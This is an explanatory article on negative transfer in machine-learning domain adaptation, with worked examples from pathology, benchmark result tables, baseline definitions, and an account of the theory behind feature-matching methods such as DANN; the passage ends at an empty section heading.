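# Negative transfer in domain adaptation: why failures go unreported and what that hides about where models generalise

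## What domain adaptation does and what can change between domains

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning that deals with models that learn from one kind of data, the source domain, and then have to work on another, the target domain. An adaptation method adjusts the model for the target, usually using examples from the target. The adjustment often makes the model more accurate on the target, but it can also make it less accurate, which researchers call negative transfer.

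A tumour classifier, for example, works on scans of the thin tissue slices from which pathologists diagnose many cancers. A laboratory stains each slice with dyes and scans it at high magnification, and the classifier labels a small square of the scan, called a patch, as "tumour" or "normal". Laboratories prepare their stains differently and use different scanners, so similar tissue can look quite different from one hospital to the next. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such changes, includes Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node patches from five hospitals, and names staining as the likely main difference between the hospitals.

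The difference greatly reduces accuracy. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an ordinary image network trained on patches from three of these hospitals correctly classified 96.6% of new patches from the same three, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the other two. Half the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%.

The problem persists in larger models. Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on large numbers of slides as a starting point for many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every model it compared strongly encoded which hospital an image came from, and that all but one encoded this more strongly than the biology.

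### Which data a method may use

A hospital scanner produces slide images every working day, but labelling them takes much more work because a pathologist has to mark the tumour on each one. The methods that can be used at a new hospital therefore depend on which data are available, and researchers group adaptation methods into settings on that basis.

In supervised adaptation, the target hospital supplies some labelled slides, and engineers continue training the model on them. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the engineers have labelled slides from the source hospital but only unlabelled ones from the target. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) describe this in *AdaptMIL* as the realistic case for pathology, since the new hospital has plenty of slides but nobody with time to annotate them.

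In source-free adaptation, the source data is also unavailable. The old hospital shares its trained classifier but not its patients' slides. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *COSMO*, give privacy and storage limits as the reasons. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) separately lists a stricter version in which the source model is unavailable too.

Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier during use. *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) explains that test-time methods differ from source-free methods mostly in timing. A source-free method goes through all the target images many times before anyone relies on the result, whereas a test-time method processes each image once, as it arrives. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) distinguishes a target that stays the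 same from one that keeps changing, as it would if the laboratory switched stain supplier halfway through the year.

The engineers have no target labels outside the supervised setting, so they cannot directly check whether accuracy at the new hospital went up or down.

### What can change between two hospitals

Here $X$ is the image, $Y$ is its label, and $S$ and $T$ denote source and target. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions for medical images, which depend on which part of the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ changes and which part stays the same. The small numerical examples below are invented.

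Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P_S(X) \neq P_T(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Suppose 90% of patches at the source hospital have a pale stain and 10% a dark one, while at the target hospital 20% are pale and 80% dark. A pathologist would give any particular patch the same label at either hospital. The classifier was trained on few dark patches, and is right on 98% of pale patches and 70% of dark ones. Its accuracy is then 95.2% at the source (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70) and 75.6% at the target.

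Label shift is a change in label frequencies, $P_S(Y) \neq P_T(Y)$, while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Suppose half the patches contain tumour at the source hospital and a tenth do at the target, with tumour looking the same at both. A classifier that catches 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of normal patches has 90% accuracy at both hospitals, but a patch it flags is less likely to be tumour at the target. Out of 1,000 source patches it flags 500, of which 450 are tumour, and out of 1,000 target patches it flags 180, of which only 90 are. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how to correct for label shift when the target tumour rate is known, by weighting each training example by the ratio of its label's target frequency to its source frequency. In this example, a tumour patch would count 0.2 times and a normal one 1.8 times.

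Concept shift is a change in which label goes with which input, so that $P_S(Y \mid X) \neq P_T(Y \mid X)$. Label shift also alters this quantity, as the flags show, but only because tumour became rarer, whereas concept shift changes the labelling rule itself. Suppose both hospitals hold the same 1,000 images, 60 of which contain only a tiny cluster of tumour cells. The source hospital labels those 60 as tumour, and the target hospital, which has a stricter size threshold, labels them as normal. A classifier that reproduces the source labels perfectly scores 100% at the source and 94% at the target. Unlabelled target images would not reveal the problem, however many there were, because they are identical to the source images. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution and think that someone may have to recalibrate the labels or redo part of the annotation.

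Abdelsamea and colleagues add conditional shift, where the disease looks different in the target images, so $P(X \mid Y)$ changes. A new stain, for example, changes the appearance of both tumour and normal tissue. Moving a model between hospitals rarely involves only one kind of shift. Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain-tumour model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients and then used in a clinic with weaker scanners and a younger population. The clinical images are worse, the brains differ in size and appearance, and the mix of tumour types is different.

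### The main families of methods

One family matches features. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, before it decides on a label. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals they are domain-invariant, and the hope is that a classifier which works on the source features will then work on the target ones. In training, engineers minimise a sum of two terms:

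$$\text{error on labelled source images} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{distance between source and target features}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the matching counts. Methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the two sets of features. CORAL compares their means and covariances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares their averages after a transformation that can capture other differences in the shape of their distributions. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) adds a second network that predicts the domain from the features, and trains the features to make those predictions fail.

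Another family of methods trains on pseudo-labels, which are the classifier's own predictions for the unlabelled target images, treated as if they were true. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, describe several versions that differ in how often the labels change. Pseudo-Label updates them with every batch of images. Noisy Student trains a "teacher" model to completion on the real labels, uses it to label the target images, trains a "student" on the result, and only then makes new labels. Many of these methods also distort the images, for instance by altering their colours, and train the model to give the same answer for each distorted copy.

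Further pretraining and fine-tuning start from a network that has already learned general image features. Further pretraining uses unlabelled slides and a substitute task that needs no labels from a pathologist. In SwAV, for example, the network sorts images into clusters and is trained to put altered copies of an image in the same cluster. Ordinary training on the labelled source slides follows. A foundation model has already had its large-scale pretraining, so engineers fine-tune it directly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fine-tuned seven pathology models to produce similar features for images of matching tissue under different stains and scanners. The models' scores on an index of robustness to hospital differences, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The researchers chose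 their final models by the same index, which somewhat inflates the gain, but accuracy on separate collections of classification tasks also mostly improved.

Methods can freely combine techniques from different families. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a foundation model by matching features one class at a time, using pseudo-labels to assign target patches to classes.

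### How to read a results table

Researchers first test most methods on a few shared benchmarks of everyday images. Each benchmark contains several domains with the same object categories, and any two domains make two source-target pairs, one in each direction. For instance, W→A means W is the source and A the target.

Office-31 is small, with 31 object categories in three domains (images from Amazon, a webcam and a DSLR camera), which gives six source-target pairs. Office-Home has 65 categories in four domains (Art, Clipart, Product and Real-World), which gives twelve. *Shuffle PatchMix Augmentation with Confidence-Margin Weighted Pseudo-Labels for Enhanced Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports 4,110 images in Office-31 and 15,588 in Office-Home. DomainNet is far larger. *IDAL* (2025) puts it at about 0.6 million images in 345 categories and six domains, which range from photographs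 to quick line drawings and give 30 pairs. Sagawa and colleagues object that benchmarks like these concentrate on shifts such as photograph to sketch, and that success on them may not carry over to hospitals or satellite images.

A results table has a column for each source-target pair, a row for each method, and an average at the end. The row to look at first is the source-only model, which learned from the source and goes to work on the target without adaptation. The figures below, for Office-Home, come from the much longer table that Li and colleagues print. They cover six of the twelve pairs, with each domain cut to its first letter and accuracy in per cent; the average is over all twelve:

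| | A→C | A→R | C→P | P→A | P→R | R→C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 43.6 | 73.8 | 60.2 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 46.4 | 59.3 |
| SHOT | 56.7 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 67.9 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| CLIP | 64.8 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 64.8 | 79.1 |

SHOT, a source-free method from 2020, beats the source-only model on all twelve pairs. CLIP, a general model of images and text, is used here without adaptation. It never uses the source, so its figures are the same for every pair that shares a target. It also beats SHOT on every pair, so an adaptation method can beat the source-only model and still lose to a strong pretrained model that hasn't been adapted. COSMO's own method, which combines CLIP with adaptation, has the best average in the full table, at 88.4.

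In *AdaptMIL*, Vardi and colleagues report a single average over all 30 source-target pairs formed by six hospitals. That average can rise even when performance falls on several pairs. In the group's earlier paper, adaptation improved on the unadapted foundation model in 93% of patch-level combinations. By the paper's counts, about five of the 72 combinations did not improve, but the averages don't show which ones.

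### Losses, and how they go missing

Adaptation can lower target accuracy when one of the conditions that transfer relies on fails. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) names three: related tasks, data distributions that are not too different, and a model that suits both domains.

Domain adaptation can make tumour classifiers less accurate. In *AdaptMIL*, Vardi and colleagues added a standard feature-matching term to a classifier of whole slides, and it did worse than the source-only model in seven of nine settings. Some of the losses were half a point. The largest was in cancer detection on Camelyon17, where balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) fell from 81.2% to 70.3%. Vardi and colleagues were proposing a replacement for the standard approach, so they had some interest in seeing it fail. Sagawa and colleagues had no method of their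 own to promote, and they found much the same on Camelyon17 patches from a new hospital. The source-only model scored 82.0%, compared with 68.4% for DANN and 67.7% for Pseudo-Label, though results varied by seven to nine points between training runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Noisy Student and SwAV did better than the source-only model, at 86.7% and 91.4%. Test-time methods have also had mixed results on tissue slides. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compared 20 of them at outlining structures, and 6 improved the overlap with the true outline while 13 reduced it.

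Failures can be absent from the literature in three ways, which call for different remedies. Perhaps nobody has tested the source-target pair. Someone may have tested it, got a poor result and never published it. Or a paper may report the loss in a table without explaining it.

Many domain pairs go untested, often because researchers lack the computing power to test them. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) tests only one DomainNet pair, Clipart→Sketch, and cites limited computing power for leaving out the rest. *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation* (2026) omits DomainNet for the same reason and uses smaller benchmarks.

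It would not help with an unexplained loss, where the experiment is finished but the analysis is missing. In *Discrepancy Minimization*, Vardi and colleagues report slide-level scores for kidney cancer of 92.93% for the adapted foundation model and 93.85% for the original. In the text, they describe this as "limited improvement". The loss is under a percentage point and may well be noise, but a reader who skips the table will not learn that the score fell. In *AdaptMIL*, by contrast, the same team investigated why accuracy fell and offered a cause.

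Unpublished results are the hardest to study because outsiders can't tell whether a domain pair was tested but not reported or never tested. Finding these results takes other methods, such as asking researchers what they ran or repeating the experiments.

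## Worse than which baseline: defining and measuring negative transfer

To measure how often adaptation fails, researchers first have to decide which baseline a failed model is worse than. This problem was already visible in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues, 2005), the short workshop paper to which Zhang and colleagues trace the study of negative transfer. The task was to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation, given the person's calendar, their relationship to the inviter and the details of the meeting. Twenty-one people, eight from a military exercise and thirteen from an academic setting, each supplied between 99 and 400 labelled invitations. The researchers chose one person as the target, kept 100 of that person's invitations for testing, and trained on between 2 and 32 of the rest. Other people's invitations were the source data.

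They compared three versions of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature of an invitation as a separate piece of evidence. The target-only version used only the target person's invitations. The pooled version merged all the invitations as though one person had received them. The transfer version built separate models for source and target, started by assuming the two were similar, and relaxed that assumption where the data didn't support it.

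The transfer version almost always did at least as well as the pooled version, but it did worse than the target-only version for many pairs of dissimilar people. Whether transfer looks safe or harmful therefore depends on the baseline. Both the harm and the benefit shrank as the number of target examples grew, since other people's invitations add little once a model has enough of a person's own.

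### A definition tied to one algorithm

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned the informal idea into a formal condition. Let $S$ be the source data, $T$ the target data and $A$ a learning algorithm. $A(S,T)$ is the model that the algorithm produces from both datasets, and $A(\varnothing,T)$ is the model that it produces without the source. $R_T$ is a model's expected error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

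$$R_T(A(S,T)) > R_T(A(\varnothing,T))$$

The negative transfer gap is the left side minus the right side. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues calculate it as the target-only model's accuracy minus the transfer model's. If the target-only model scores 80% and the transfer model 75%, the gap is +5 points, and a positive gap means that transfer reduced accuracy. Sign conventions differ, so readers need to check which one a paper uses. *When to Transfer* (2025) uses a "transfer gain" that is positive when the source helps, and describes Wang's gap with its sign reversed.

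The definition uses the same $A$ on both sides because negative transfer could never happen if it compared the best possible algorithm with access to the source against the best possible algorithm without it. A program with access could discard the source data and run the best target-only algorithm. It would do exactly as well as that algorithm, so the best algorithm with access can't be worse than the best one without.

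Comparing a particular transfer algorithm with the best possible target-only algorithm doesn't work either. A small network might score 70% with or without the source data, while a much better network could score 85% from the target data alone. Under this definition, the 15-point gap would count as negative transfer even though the source data didn't cause it. Nobody could calculate the gap in practice, because nobody knows what the best possible algorithm would score.

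Comparing the same algorithm with and without source data still leaves a choice, because a method built for two domains has no obvious one-domain version. For DANN, Wang and colleagues used the labelled target examples in place of the source examples, and trained on the unlabelled target examples as usual. Another team might reasonably have trained a plain network on the same labelled examples instead, and would have measured a somewhat different gap.

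### Target-only, source-only and in-domain baselines

Researchers use the phrase "negative transfer" for at least three comparisons. In the notation above, with $A(S,\varnothing)$ for a model that learns only from the source, they are:

| Baseline | Comparison | What a loss means |
|---|---|---|
| Target-only | $A(S,T)$ against $A(\varnothing,T)$ | Adding the source data did harm |
| Source-only | $A(S,T)$ against $A(S,\varnothing)$ | Adapting to the target did harm |
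| In-domain | $A(S,\varnothing)$ against $A(\varnothing,T)$, with labels in $T$ | Source data is a poor substitute for labelled target data |

In unsupervised adaptation, Wang's comparison becomes very easy to pass because the target-only model has no labels and can only guess, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. On Amazon→DSLR with no target labels, they damaged the source data until DANN's accuracy fell to 12.9%. The gap was still favourable, at −9.7, because the target-only model scored about 3% on a task with 31 categories. Zhang and colleagues say that the gap is impossible to compute in the unsupervised setting because there is no labelled target data.

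The two baselines give opposite results on the Camelyon17 patches from the previous section, where DANN scored 68.4% and the source-only model 82.0%. A target-only model without labels could only guess, and would be right about 50% of the time. Wang's definition therefore gives a gap of 50 − 68.4 = −18.4 points, which counts as successful transfer. But DANN scored 13.6 points lower than the source-only model. This comparison matters more to the hospital, which already has the source-only classifier and wants to know whether to adapt it.

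Papers on adaptation methods have generally used the source-only baseline without defining it. *Multi-Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2018) removed six of the 31 Office-31 categories from the target but left them in the source. DANN then did worse than an unadapted network on most pairs, which the paper takes as evidence of negative transfer. *Partial Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2018) uses the term in the same way, and *Discriminative Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019) explicitly labels its baseline "No Adaptation". But *Robust Class-Conditional Distribution Alignment for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2023), which uses the same benchmarks, describes its baseline network as trained with supervision on target data alone. DANN does worse than that network on several pairs, and the paper also calls this negative transfer. If that description is right, the paper is comparing DANN with a network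 trained on labelled target data, not one trained only on the source.

"Negative transfer" has an even looser meaning in in-domain comparisons. Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals*, tested whether a classifier trained on one collection of recordings to identify why babies cry works on another. In the main test, the classifier separated cries of pain or discomfort from other cries in three public collections. Wu extracted features from each recording in five ways, four using pretrained audio networks and one using handcrafted measurements, and trained a small classifier on the features. With six source-target pairs of collections, this gave 30 results, or cells. In each, Wu compared a classifier trained on another collection with one trained on the target collection.

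The transferred classifier was significantly worse in 18 of the 30 cells after correction for multiple comparisons. (The abstract gives 17, but the body and appendix give 18.) Wu concludes that negative transfer is the norm. However, the transferred classifiers were trained without any target recordings and were not adapted. Wu therefore measured how much accuracy a user loses by having no labelled target data. By that standard, almost any domain shift that reduces accuracy would count as negative transfer, even without any attempt at adaptation. Wu partly concedes this, and warns that the summary ratio also reflects differences in training-set size, label mix and the difficulty of each collection.

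The difficulty of the target matters a great deal. On donateacry, a noisy crowdsourced corpus, classifiers trained on the CryClass collection beat the in-domain ones with all five sets of features, though none of the five differences was individually significant. The in-domain classifiers were easy to beat because they were weak, scoring between 0.42 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. CryClass's larger size doesn't fully explain the result. When Wu cut CryClass down to the size of donateacry's training set and retested three of the networks, all three still scored higher on average than the in-domain classifiers.

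Wu also trained classifiers on both collections together. The target has labels here, but the two baselines still give conflicting verdicts. With features from the speech network wav2vec2, the donateacry scores were 0.571 for the target-only classifier, 0.786 for the source-only one and 0.706 for the one trained on both. Joint training therefore scored 0.135 higher than target-only training and 0.080 lower than source-only training. (Restricting the first two classifiers to hunger against pain, the task Wu set the joint one, gives 0.580 and 0.801, so the order stays the same.) Wu writes that joint training was best in all four settings tested, overlooking the loss to source-only training shown in the table.

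### How the gap changes with noise and target labels

Wang and colleagues wanted to see what drives the gap, but the domains in standard benchmarks were too similar to show much negative transfer, so they deliberately corrupted the source data. They applied random distortions, such as rotation, flipping and speckles, to each source image with a chosen probability (the noise level). Independently, they replaced its label with one picked at random, using the same probability in the main experiments. At a noise level of 0.9, about 1% of source examples undergo neither change.

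They trained on half the target images and tested on the other half, varying the share of labelled training images from 0 to 50%. The table gives DANN's negative transfer gap on Amazon→DSLR, averaged over five runs. The target-only accuracies are calculated from the gaps.

| Target labels | Target-only accuracy | No noise | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.7 | Noise 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
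| 10% | about 50% | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 |
| 30% | about 79% | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 |
| 50% | about 89% | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 |

With 10% of the labels, the source goes from very useful to very harmful as the noise rises. The source is harmful even without added noise when 50% of the labels are used. DANN scored 84.5% with the clean Amazon photographs and would have scored about 89% without them.

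In the last column, DANN's accuracy rises from 12.9% to 65.4% as it gets more target labels, but transfer goes from helping to hurting because the target-only model improves faster. This is why Wang and colleagues describe negative transfer as relative. Gaps reported in different papers can't be compared unless the papers used similar amounts of labelled target data.

The type of damage also seems to matter. In a separate test on Webcam→DSLR, a pair of very similar domains, the team distorted the images but left the labels correct, a case of covariate shift. Three methods, including DANN, showed no negative transfer. Even with noise applied to every source image and 30% of the target labels available, their gaps lay between −6.2 and −8.0. When the team damaged both images and labels on that pair, at a level of 0.7 and with the same share of target labels, DANN's gap was +1.8. This suggests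 that wrong labels are more harmful than distorted images, but the evidence comes from one unusually easy pair. Random labels are also a crude stand-in for concept shift, since two hospitals that label differently usually do so in a consistent way.

A broader comparison covered eight methods, with noise at 0.7 and at most three labelled target images per category. Two older methods ran on four source-target pairs, and six deep-learning methods ran on eight pairs. The average gaps for the deep methods look mild, ranging from −2.7 for GTA, which generates artificial images during training, to +4.4 for ADDA, an adversarial method related to DANN. A deep version of CORAL averaged 0.0.

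The individual pairs look worse than the averages. Transfer with deep CORAL made results worse (a positive gap) on five of its eight pairs, but the gap of −18.9 on Webcam→DSLR nearly cancelled these out. Anyone who read only the average would conclude that transfer made no difference. DANN averaged +3.0 and had a positive gap on seven of eight pairs. Even GTA, the best of the group, had a positive gap on four.

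### Filtering out harmful source examples

Wang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the discriminator gate. Ordinary DANN trains its classifier on every source example with equal weight, including the ones that have nothing to teach about the target. The gate gives each source example its own weight. It reuses DANN's second network, the one that guesses the domain, but shows it the label along with the image features. If $D(x,y)$ is that network's estimate of the probability that image $x$ with label $y$ comes from the target, the weight is

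$$w(x,y) = \frac{D(x,y)}{1 - D(x,y)}$$

For a perfect discriminator, this ratio equals $P_T(x,y)/P_S(x,y)$, which is how many times as common the pair is in the target as in the source. A source example that is equally likely to have come from either domain has $D = 0.5$ and a weight of 1. A mug randomly labelled "keyboard" is unlike anything in the target, so its $D$ might be 0.1 and its weight about 1/9. The full method also trains the features so that their joint distribution with the labels matches across domains.

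On Amazon→DSLR at noise 0.9 with 30% of target labels, the gate raised DANN's accuracy from 51.3% to 80.6%, and the gap fell from +28.4 to −0.9. In the broader comparison, the gate improved all six deep methods on all eight pairs. It did little harm where the source was already good, as on clean Webcam→DSLR, where accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary DANN's.

Without target labels, as in unsupervised adaptation, the remedy did almost nothing. At noise 0.9, accuracy rose only from 12.9% to 13.2%, because the discriminator was trained without labelled target examples and could not identify which source labels were wrong. The remedy therefore works mainly where a user could have trained a decent target-only model and discovered the problem that way.

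The team also compared the gate with an "oracle" version of DANN, with every damaged source example removed by hand. With noise at 0.3 and 10% of target labels, ordinary DANN scored 54.3%, the gated version 60.7% and the oracle 85.4%, so the gate achieved about a fifth of the gain from perfect filtering. At noise 0.7, the gated version matched or slightly beat the oracle, probably because perfect filtering leaves only about 9% of the source examples.

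The team also tested a version of the gated method that kept the weighting but dropped feature matching. It averaged 67.3% across four settings, compared with 61.7% for ordinary DANN, which matches features and weights every source example equally. In these noisy settings, choosing the right source examples mattered more than matching features across domains.

### Losses inside a net gain

All these comparisons reduce a model to one score, but a model can beat its baseline overall while getting many examples wrong that the baseline got right. Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hidden Negative Transfer in Sequential Transfer Learning for Domain Adaptation*, counted such examples for language models trained first on labelled news text and then on a small set of labelled tweets. Their target-only baselines were the same models trained from scratch on the tweets.

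Pretraining on news improved the overall score on all five tweet datasets. For each one, the team also counted the words that the from-scratch model got wrong and the transfer model got right, and the words for which it was the other way round. With each count taken as a share of all $N$ words, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{N_{\text{corrected}}}{N} - \frac{N_{\text{falsified}}}{N}$$

On a dataset for splitting tweets into phrases, transfer corrected about 4.7% of the predictions and introduced errors in about 1.7%, for a net gain of about 3 percentage points. In a validation set of 2,242 words, that is roughly 105 words corrected and 38 newly wrong.

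Some of the new errors came from capitalisation. In news text, a capital letter in the middle of a sentence almost always marks a name, so the transfer model took "Night" and "Charity" in tweets for proper nouns and "Father" for a person's name. It also labelled "wont", short for "will not", as an ordinary verb, and abbreviations and misspellings misled it too. A longer paper by the same team, *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units* (2021), looks for the cause in the network's individual units. After the news training, one unit responded to names such as "George" and "Washington". During training on tweets, it came to respond to any capitalised word, including "Man" and "Father".

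Longer pretraining on news increased both kinds of change. The share of spoiled predictions rose quickly in the last rounds of pretraining on two of the tweet datasets. It stayed almost flat on a third, which uses the same grammatical tags as the news source. Meftah and colleagues suggest that late pretraining makes the network too specific to the source's labelling scheme.

*Transfer Risk Map* (2025) analyses negative transfer in even smaller units, pixel by pixel in medical images. This level of detail is useful because transfer may spoil predictions mostly for one type of input. For example, a tumour classifier could gain three points overall and still get worse at recognising one rare kind of tumour.

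Some of the 1.7% may not be due to transfer. Two networks that start from different random numbers and train on identical data will also disagree about some words, and Meftah and colleagues don't measure how many. A similar count from outside domain adaptation suggests that this variation could matter. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tests methods by which a model improves itself, and counts the problems the model newly solves and newly fails after training. For a method based on majority voting, one run on 175 problems gained 20 and lost 11. Another run gained 19 and lost 29, and a third gained 18 and lost 24. The number gained hardly changed, but the number lost more than doubled, which turned a net gain into a net loss.

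### Seeds, error bars and multiple comparisons

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the result changes with the seed, the number that fixes those choices. Several of the small positive gaps in Wang's experiment are no larger than this variation. The gap of +1.2 on Amazon→DSLR counts as negative transfer under the definition, but DANN's accuracy in that cell varied by ±2.1 points over the five runs. On Webcam→DSLR, the gap is +1.6 and the variation is ±4.3. The gaps of +18.4 and +28.4 are far outside these ranges.

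*BanglishDepYT* (2026) shows that a single run can mislead. It tests whether further pretraining on text from the target domain helps a language model to detect signs of depression in Bengali social media posts. The further-pretrained model beat the baseline on eight of ten seeds and did worse on two. A team that ran only one seed would have had a one-in-five chance of reporting negative transfer from a step that usually helps. The two reversals came from the baseline's two best runs, and the baseline's scores varied nearly three times as much as the further-pretrained model's, so the reversals mostly reflect chance variation in the baseline.

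Five runs, as in Wang's experiment, may also be too few to detect a real loss. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), from a different branch of machine learning, uses simulation to estimate how often a standard significance test would detect that one method's worst-case result was 1.5 times another's. The test detects this difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten, and 84% with fifteen. These figures depend on how noisy the experiment is, so they won't carry over exactly, but "no significant difference" after five runs is weak evidence that adaptation did no harm.

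The baseline can also shift. Meftah and colleagues use the same dataset of names in tweets in both papers. The transfer model scores 41.92 in the workshop paper and 41.25 in the longer one, while the from-scratch model scores 40.36 and then 36.75. The apparent benefit of transfer therefore grows from 1.6 points to 4.5, entirely because the baseline is weaker.

Testing many source-target pairs creates the opposite risk, of finding losses that aren't there. Rosenstein and colleagues counted a pair as positive or negative transfer if the difference passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and they mention no correction for the number of pairs. Twenty-one people make 420 ordered pairs. If the researchers had tested them all and transfer had no effect, about 21 pairs would still have passed by chance at each training size. Chance alone can't explain the large shares of negative pairs in their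 results, but it might explain any individual pair.

Wu used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among significant results to 5%. It removed only one of 19 significant losses. Wu also adjusted for the similarity between recordings from the same phone, which carry less information than the same number of independent recordings. In a version of the test restricted to actual cries, this adjustment raised one result's p-value from 0.004 to 0.092, so it was no longer significant.

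Wu ran everything in that audit with three seeds, but the small classifiers give almost identical answers whatever the seed. The error bars are therefore close to zero and don't reflect the uncertainty, which comes from the recordings. One of the three collections has only 30 test clips, and Wu calculates that a classifier that gets all 30 right could still have a true accuracy as low as 88.4%.

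## How matching source and target features can raise target error

Feature-matching methods account for several of the losses described so far, including DANN's 13.6-point drop below the source-only model on Camelyon17. The case for these methods rests on a theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009), which shows that three quantities together limit a classifier's target error. Measuring one of them, the joint error, requires target labels, and matching features can increase that error.

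### The theorem behind feature matching

The theorem covers problems with two classes. Let $h$ be a classifier from some family, such as all networks of a given design. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows, its target error satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda^*$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of source images that the classifier gets wrong. Engineers have the source labels, so they can measure this error and train the network to reduce it.

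The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how much the source and target inputs differ, relative to a family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions for any pair, and it doesn't depend on labels. In practice, researchers approximate it by training another classifier to distinguish source images from target images. If that classifier's error rate is $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which ranges from 0 when the classifier does no better than chance to 2 when it is always right.

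The joint error $\lambda^*$ is the source error plus the target error of whichever single classifier in the family has the smallest total. If it is large, no classifier does well in both domains, and source labels are a poor guide to the target. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as $\lambda$. The star distinguishes it from the weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the matching counts.)

The theorem assumes fixed inputs, and Ben-David and colleagues regard a small joint error as the most relevant case for adaptation. But a method that learns new features changes the classifier's inputs, so it also changes the joint error. Suppose the source error is 3%, half the divergence is 20% and the joint error is 4%. The target error is then at most their sum, 27%. Matching the features might cut the 20% to 2% but raise the joint error to 40%, which raises the limit to 45%. An engineer without target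 labels sees only the 3% and the 2%, and concludes that the adaptation went well.

A higher upper bound on target error doesn't prove that the error itself rises. Later papers also derived lower bounds, which showed that it can.

### How DANN matches features

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built DANN directly on this theory. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into features, a label predictor guesses the label from the features, and a domain classifier guesses from the same features whether the image came from the source or the target. In the image experiments, one training step goes as follows:

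1. The program draws 128 images, half of them labelled source images and half unlabelled target images.
2. The feature extractor computes features for all 128.
3. The label predictor guesses labels for the source images, and the program calculates a label loss $L_y$, which is high when the guesses are poor.
4. The domain classifier guesses the domain of every image, which gives a domain loss $L_d$.
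5. The program adjusts the label predictor to lower $L_y$ and the domain classifier to lower $L_d$. It adjusts the feature extractor to lower $L_y$ and raise $L_d$.

The last adjustment makes the method adversarial. If $\theta_f$ stands for the feature extractor's parameters and $\mu$ for the step size, the update is

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

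Without the second minus sign, training would make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues implement this sign with a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0 and approaches 1 during training, because the domain classifier's early predictions are too noisy to be useful.

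Training therefore lowers the source error and the divergence. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that target error can be low only if the joint error is low, but none of the five steps controls the joint error. The domain classifier can also use any difference between the domains, including how common each label is. If tumour is more common at the target hospital, features that indicate tumour also help the classifier recognise target patches, so training pushes the feature extractor to weaken those features.

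DANN often improves target accuracy. When trained on photographed house numbers (SVHN) and adapted to handwritten digits (MNIST), it reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for the source-only model. From MNIST to SVHN, it did no better than the unadapted model's accuracy of about 25%, which Ganin and colleagues report as a failure. On Amazon product reviews, a small version of DANN beat the same network without adaptation on nine of twelve source-target pairs and tied on one. It lost by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two, both of which had book reviews as the source.

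The review data also show that adaptation can succeed without a lower divergence. Compared with the raw data, features from an older method called mSDA made the domains easier to tell apart, yet they also raised the plain network's score on all twelve pairs. The theorem only sets an upper limit on target error, so this result does not contradict it, although Ganin and colleagues say that it seems to. mSDA may have lowered the joint error by more than it raised the divergence.

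### When the label mix differs

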